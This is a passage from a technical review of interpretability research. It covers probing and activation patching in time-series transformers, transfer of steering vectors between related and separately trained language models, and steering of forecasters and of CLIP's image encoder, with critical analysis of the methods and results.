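Bao and colleagues ask how a model's architecture determines what its heads and feed-forward layers do. Kim and Kim (2026) studied this in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, using small models each trained on one dataset. They applied linear probes before and after each part of the first layer to read properties such as a patch's variance. In PatchTST with patches of 16 values, attention raised the probes' accuracy by 6.4 percentage points on average, and the feed-forward network raised it by 20.4. When each token held a single value, attention added 10.9 points and the feed-forward network only 2.3. A feed-forward network processes one token at a time, and a single value has no variance.

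Kim and Kim then removed attention altogether from trained PatchTST models, which raised their squared error by 14.4%. But models trained without attention from the start did 2.0% worse than the originals on average, and at most 5.4% worse on any dataset. These models can't contain an induction circuit, because their patches interact only in the final linear layer. That layer can copy from a fixed lag, such as 24 hours earlier, but it can't search for a match.

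By contrast, disabling the induction heads of small language models greatly reduced in-context learning. The training data probably explains the difference. A model trained only on one city's electricity use can store the daily cycle in its weights, while Chronos has to find the cycle of a series it has never seen. Searching the input is useful mainly in the second case. If this is right, copying heads should appear in forecasters trained on many kinds of series and be rare in those trained on one.

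These results don't explain why Chronos-Bolt needs so few of its feed-forward layers, since it also reads patches of 16 values. Perhaps the small network that embeds its patches already computes properties such as variance. Kim and Kim restrict their method to models with linear embeddings for this reason.

### Activation patching in a small classifier

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification* (Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues, 2025) applied activation patching to a transformer that classifies time series rather than forecasting them. The model identifies which of nine speakers is pronouncing Japanese vowels, using recordings from the JapaneseVowels dataset with 12 channels and 25 time steps. It has three layers with eight attention heads each and classified 97.6% of the 370 test recordings correctly.

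The researchers took two recordings of the same speaker, one that the model classified correctly and one that it got wrong. In the second, it gave the correct speaker a probability of only 0.11. They then copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one:

- Copying all the heads in layer 0 raised the probability by 0.89, to almost 1. Later layers had smaller effects.
- Copying only head 6 of layer 0 raised it by 0.68.
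- Copying head 6 at one time step at a time had the largest effects at steps 1, 16, 21 and 23, each above 0.05. The effects of all 25 steps added up to only 0.43, so the steps work partly in combination.

In a second pair of recordings, from a different speaker, layer 0 again had the largest effect, raising the probability from 0.18 to 0.86. But the most important head was head 3, with an effect of only 0.19, and the main time steps were 0, 3, 17 and 23. The study tested only these two pairs, out of nine errors in the test set. Its results therefore support the importance of the first layer more than that of any particular head.

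The time steps also need careful interpretation, because three convolutional layers mix each step with its neighbors before the transformer. The vector at step 16, for example, can contain information from steps 12 to 20. Short recordings also end in zero padding, so some of the late steps may contain information about where a recording ends but none about the voice.

The method transfers from language models, since activation patching can locate components that change a time-series classifier's answer. But Kalnāre and colleagues did not identify what those heads compute, so there is no mechanism to compare with one in a language model. We would also expect the effect of layer 0 if copying its output simply carried over the correct speaker's identity from the other recording. Patching in activations from a different speaker would test this. If the model then classified the recording as that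 speaker's, layer 0 would be passing on information about identity, and researchers could look for the heads that extract it.

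## Can steering be carried over to another model?

"Steering transfers" can mean that a direction found in one model also steers another, perhaps after some translation (direct reuse). It can also mean only that the technique works in models that forecast or classify, with new directions found for each model (method transfer). The evidence for these two claims comes from different experiments.

### Steering a model's fine-tuned relatives

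Let $g$ stand for all the layers after the point where researchers add a direction $v$ to the activations $h$. For a small strength $\alpha$, the output changes by about

$$g(h + \alpha v) - g(h) \approx \alpha J v ,$$

where the matrix $J$ holds the sensitivity of each output to each activation. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them little. $J$ should then change little too, and the same $v$ should have a similar effect. But this isn't guaranteed, as Ward and colleagues showed with a backtracking direction that steered a reasoning model but not the base model it came from.

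In 2023, Rimsky and colleagues introduced a standard way to extract steering vectors from contrasting examples. In an early test of transfer, they found that vectors from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model. OLMo's persona vectors later transferred from base to chat model too.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, extended the test to models specialized in mathematics. They trained their steering vectors instead of extracting them. With the model's weights frozen, they used reinforcement learning to adjust one vector per layer so that the model would get more problems right. They then moved complete sets of vectors between versions of the same model. In the table, 100% is the gain from the recipient's own vectors and 0% is no gain.

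| Recipient | Vectors from base | Vectors from chat version | Vectors from mathematics version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 100% | 28% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat | 74% | 100% | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | 100% | 38% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B chat | 94% | 100% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B mathematics | 36% | 21% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 100% | 36% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B chat | 55% | 100% | −34% |
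| Qwen2.5-7B mathematics | 32% | 5% | 100% |

Steering vectors from the base models kept 55–94% of their effect in the chat versions but only about a third in the mathematics versions. This fits the pattern for feature dictionaries, which also transfer worse when further training has changed the model more. Transfer was weaker still between the chat and mathematics versions, and in one case the transferred vector did worse than no steering.

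The gains also depend on the direction of transfer. Vectors from the chat versions gave the base models only 28–38% of the possible gain. The similarity between two vectors can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. Perhaps a base model's vectors also have to produce habits that a chat model learns in chat training, such as laying out a solution in steps. A chat model's vectors might not produce those habits, which would make them less useful to a base model.

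Some of the transferred gain may come only from changing the first word of the answer. When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised accuracy by 10–11 points, about 75% of that vector's gain. Related models have similar output matrices, so a vector that promotes a good opening word could work in all of them even if they share no reasoning mechanism. The transfer test used vectors at every layer, which probably did more than this. Comparing their gain with the gain from adding the opening word alone would show how much more.

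Any test of transfer also needs to check how well the recipient's own vectors work. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compares extracted vectors with trained ones on 18 models. The extracted vectors nearly matched the trained ones at making models write bullet points (0.88 against 0.89). For writing in French, talking like a pirate or acting as a grumpy critic, they did no better than no steering, while the trained vectors scored 0.19 to 0.43. If a vector like these fails in a second model, the cause may be poor extraction rather than the transfer. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) accounts for this when moving sentiment vectors between separately fine-tuned descendants of one model. For vectors in the feed-forward network, it reports transfer only at the one layer of three where the recipient's own vectors had a consistently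 detectable effect.

### Translating a direction between separately trained models

Two models trained from different random weights have unrelated coordinates and often different widths. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions and GPT-2 medium has 1,024, so a vector from one can't even be added to the other's activations. Researchers therefore run both models on the same text and fit a map from one residual stream to the other:

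$$h_B \approx A h_A + b .$$

If the steering direction is the difference between a model's average activations on French and English text, mapping both averages and subtracting cancels the constant $b$:

$$v_B = (A\bar h_{\text{French}} + b) - (A\bar h_{\text{English}} + b) = A\,(\bar h_{\text{French}} - \bar h_{\text{English}}) = A v_A .$$

For example, suppose that the map turns vectors by 90 degrees, doubles their length and then adds a constant:

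$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If model A's average activation is (1, 2) on English and (2, 2) on French, the steering direction from English to French is their difference, (1, 0). The map sends the two averages to (−1, 3) and (−1, 5), so the direction in model B is (0, 2), which is $Av_A$. Adding the original (1, 0) to model B would move its activations at right angles to that direction. (0, 2) is also twice as long as (1, 0), so the steering strength has to be set again.

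Adding the constant to the mapped vector would give (3, 3), and the extra (3, 1) is unrelated to French. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), which maps steering vectors from small models to larger ones in the same family, does include the constant in its formula. This adds the same extra component to every behavior's vector, which is harmless only if the constant is small.

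Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested such maps on three pairs of models: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained a map in each direction on web text and penalized the pair of maps if going there and back did not return the original activation:

$$\begin{aligned} \mathcal{L} = {} & \mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow h_A,\, h_B) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow h_B,\, h_A) \\ & + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\downarrow T_\uparrow h_A,\, h_A) + \mathrm{MSE}(T_\uparrow T_\downarrow h_B,\, h_B). \end{aligned}$$

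Here $T_\uparrow$ maps activations from the smaller model to the larger one, and $T_\downarrow$ maps them back. "Stitching" means running the early layers of one model, mapping the activations, and finishing in the later layers of the other. Stitching GPT-2 small into GPT-2 medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model and 2.77 for the medium one. Stitching Gemma 2 2B into 9B gave 3.28, worse than either model alone (2.52 and 2.36). A simple map therefore preserves much, but not all, of the information the later layers use.

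The same maps can convert an entire SAE. For the Gemma pair, this doubled the unexplained variance from 0.21 to 0.42, so the converted SAE is a poor substitute for one trained on the larger model. It can still be a good starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, training from the converted SAE needed 30–50% less compute to reach a high explained variance.

Probes transferred better than steering did. Across eight classification datasets, probes trained on Pythia-70M's activations and applied to mapped activations from Pythia-160M were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160M. Probes that used only a few SAE features also transferred fairly well, except on datasets about programming languages and human languages.

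### Which directions get lost in translation?

To test steering, Chen and colleagues tried to make the Gemma models answer English prompts in 20 other European languages. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of translated sentences. While the model wrote its answer, they set each activation's component along the vector to its average value on text in the target language. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language for seven languages and the average for all 20. Without steering, the percentage was never above 1%.

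| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

In the 2B model, vectors mapped from the larger model had about half the effect of the 2B model's own vectors. Transfer into the 9B model looks better on average, mostly because many of the 9B model's own vectors failed. In French, for example, its own vector worked on 9% of prompts and the mapped one on 69%. In the six languages where the 9B model's own vectors worked at least half the time, they averaged 75%, compared with 34% for the mapped vectors.

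A language detector judged the answers, so garbled French could score as well as fluent French. The researchers also set the steering strength using the recipient's activations on text in the target language, so the transfer still required examples of the behavior.

Transfer worked best for the languages most common in web text. The researchers fitted the maps to mostly English web text, so the maps may have learned little about directions that matter only for Czech, even if both models represent Czech similarly. Fitting the maps to multilingual text would test this. The same problem could affect specialized subjects. A map fitted to general text might transfer a direction for politeness but not one for drug interactions.

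Chat formatting seems to cause a similar problem. With the instruction-tuned Gemma models, mapped vectors for following formatting instructions had weaker effects and never outperformed the recipient's own vectors. The researchers suspect this is because they extracted the vectors at the end of the prompt, next to the special tokens that structure a chat, but excluded such tokens when fitting the maps. Some of the vectors also came from only about ten pairs of examples.

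Chen and colleagues also compared how well structural and semantic SAE features transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences with new content but the same structure, for example turning "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" into "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it was active on every version, as one for the last comma in a list would be, and semantic if it was active on only some, as one for food would be. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The larger model may use its extra dimensions mostly for more specific meanings.

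A transferred feature can also gain a new role. One feature in GPT-2 small turns off an attention head by making it attend to the start of the text. After transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still turned off one head but also activated another.

These pairs all come from the same family. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) proposes a way to transfer directions to other families without fitting a map for each pair. The method expresses a direction in terms of a shared set of anchor texts, averages the results from several source models, and rebuilds the direction in a new model from that model's activations on the same texts. This last step requires no examples of the behavior.

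Evidence that translated directions work across models is still limited. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes a study by Agarwal that translated concept directions between all 20 ordered pairs of five models. The translated directions had the intended effect 71.0% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the recipient's own directions and 65.7% for a baseline. With only five models, the translated directions' advantage was not statistically significant. The study also used the best of several strengths for each pair, which can make even a weak direction look successful.

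### Steering a forecast

In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2025) steered Chronos's encoder and MOMENT, a model trained to reconstruct missing patches of a time series.

They generated flat lines, rising lines and sine waves, ran them through the model, and took the median activation for each type of series at every layer and position. The steering matrix for periodicity at layer $\ell$ is the difference between two of these medians:

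$$S_\ell = M_\ell^{\text{wave}} - M_\ell^{\text{flat}}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \lambda S_\ell .$$

Each row of $S_\ell$ applies to one position in the series. The steered models produced a wave when given a flat line. The matrix for a trend produced a rising line, and an equal mixture of the two matrices produced a rising wave. Using means instead of medians made no difference. Steering worked well on MOMENT with $\lambda = 1$, while Chronos needed about 0.1. Values below 0.1 often had no visible effect, and values above 2 could produce meaningless output.

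Steering a single position did not work, so the researchers had to steer all of them. This makes sense because a wave is high at some positions and low at others. A change at one position indicates little about the rest, and adding the same vector everywhere could not specify where the peaks should be. In a chat model, by contrast, the same direction for French can be added at every token.

It also means that the matrix may not represent periodicity in general. In the listed settings, every flat-based wave has the same amplitude, period and starting point, and only its average level varies. For a flat input, adding the full difference at one layer gives roughly

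$$M_\ell^{\text{flat}} + \left(M_\ell^{\text{wave}} - M_\ell^{\text{flat}}\right) = M_\ell^{\text{wave}},$$

so the later layers receive much the same activations as if the input had been that particular wave. It would be surprising if they didn't then produce one. A stronger test would build the matrix from waves with random starting points. The information about where each peak falls would mostly cancel out, so a matrix that still produced waves would come closer to representing periodicity itself.

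The rising wave is more interesting because it required the model to combine two interventions. It fits Pandey and colleagues' finding that the activations for a mixture of patterns are often nearly parallel to the sum of the activations for its parts. But the evidence for steering is mainly example plots, which don't show how accurately $\lambda$ controls the slope or height of the output. Steering may also have little effect in smaller forecasters, as Yıldırım found when amplifying features in a one-layer PatchTST.

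### Steering just before the output

In many classifiers, the last step is linear. If the vector $h$ reaches that step, the scores are $s = Wh + c$, with one row of $W$ and one constant in $c$ for each class. Adding a direction just before it gives

$$s' = W(h + \alpha v) + c = s + \alpha W v .$$

The shift in scores, $\alpha Wv$, does not depend on $h$, so it is the same for every input. Suppose the direction adds −0.5, 0 and 4 to every image's scores for "cat", "dog" and "fox". An image that scored 2, 1 and −1 now scores 1.5, 1 and 3, so the classifier's prediction changes from "cat" to "fox".

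Adding $\alpha Wv$ to the constants $c$ would have the same effect, and this requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Successful steering at this point in the network is therefore little evidence of how the model works. Even a random direction will change the scores somewhat, and with enough strength it can change the answer.

Wiliński and colleagues tested steering on heartbeat recordings, using MOMENT with a separate classifier. They chose 30 heartbeats that the classifier had correctly labeled as normal and steered them toward the median activations of abnormal ones. The classifier then labeled all 30 as abnormal. The equation doesn't guarantee this result, because the steering took place inside MOMENT. But moving activations from one group toward another should change the answer of any classifier that separates the groups well. The test would be more informative if it used random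 directions of the same length as a control and checked whether MOMENT's reconstructions of the steered heartbeats resemble real abnormal ones.

The same caution applies to forecasters with a linear output layer. *TimeSAE* reports that changing a feature in MOMENT shifts the forecast in proportion to the change. That would be informative for features in early layers, whose effects pass through many nonlinear steps, but proportional shifts are guaranteed for features just before a linear output layer.

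### Label-free steering of CLIP

Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, steered CLIP's image encoder without using labels. They trained a TopK SAE on the encoder's final CLS vectors. For each new image with vector $x$, they multiplied the strengths of its active features by $\gamma$, subtracted the ordinary reconstruction, and added $\lambda$ times the difference to $x$. Because the decoder is linear, the result simplifies to

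$$x + \alpha\,(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + \alpha\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha = \lambda(\gamma - 1),$$

where $b_{\text{pre}}$ is close to the average image vector and $\epsilon$ is the SAE's reconstruction error. The method therefore moves each image away from the average image.

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its vector with a vector $t_k$ for the caption of each class. Leaving aside the SAE's error and CLIP's normalization steps, the steered score for class $k$ is $(1+\alpha)\,t_k \cdot x - \alpha\, t_k \cdot b_{\text{pre}}$. Dividing by $1 + \alpha$ doesn't change which class wins, so CLIP in effect compares

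$$t_k \cdot x \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\; t_k \cdot b_{\text{pre}} .$$

The second term is the same for every image. It reduces the score of classes whose captions resemble the average image, since CLIP might otherwise predict those classes too often. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the best settings were $\lambda = 2.1$ and $\gamma = 1.5$. These settings give an $\alpha$ of 1.05 and a correction of about half the average image's score.

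The correction raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 61.1% to 64.5% with one version of CLIP and from 64.0% to 68.1% with another. On two other datasets, the gains were between 0.9 and 1.8 points. But the formula suggests that most of the benefit may not depend on the SAE. Subtracting part of the average image vector directly would be a simple test of this.

Accuracy fell as the researchers extended steering to earlier layers. With the second version of CLIP, it was 68.1% when they steered only the last layer, 65.7% with the last two, and 59.4% with the last three, which is below the unsteered 64.0%. The drop may occur because the method mainly corrects the final scores, but it could also occur because steering more layers makes the total intervention larger. Steering one earlier layer alone would separate the two explanations.

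The SAE can also lower accuracy when it reconstructs images badly, because its error becomes part of the steering vector. Steering with an SAE trained on three datasets lowered accuracy on photographs of aircraft from 24.9% to 18.6%. The researchers avoided this by turning off steering for images with a high reconstruction error. Accuracy returned to 24.9%, but only because this turned off steering for nearly every aircraft image.

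### Do SAE features steer better than simpler methods?

In a further test, Chatzoudis and colleagues used the true labels of similar images to choose which SAE features to amplify. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 85.4%. Steering without an SAE, using differences between average CLIP vectors, reached 84.1%. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the other version of CLIP, steering without an SAE did better, reaching 80.4% compared with 73.3% for steering with one. The large gains therefore came mostly from the labels.

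Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models. In AxBench, a steering benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model must follow an instruction while working a given concept into its answer. Another language model scores the answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines beat SAEs and that prompting worked best.

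Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the problem was largely how features were chosen and labeled. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and labeled the features with the tags users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature got the label "baseball", for example, if it was active mostly on posts with that tag and on most of those posts. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one for all features. On several of the sites' topics, SAE steering then scored about as well as AxBench's reference result for LoRA, but still below prompting.

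The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs. AxBench tests whether a method can produce a concept someone else chose, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels on each site. Their concepts may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher on them too. Running LoRA on the same concepts would make the comparison fair. The result does show that some SAE features control what their labels describe, but finding those features requires labeled text. The same text is enough to compute a steering vector directly from the difference between average activations.

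Forecasting models and many image classifiers can't follow a written prompt, so steering doesn't have to outperform prompting there, but it still has to outperform simple baselines. An analyst who wants a forecast to rise can add a rising line to it, and the owner of a classifier can adjust its constants. Steering would have a clear advantage if it changed how the model interprets its input. For example, a steering direction might make a forecasting model treat a sudden jump in sales as permanent instead of temporary, so that it continues the usual weekly pattern at the new level.
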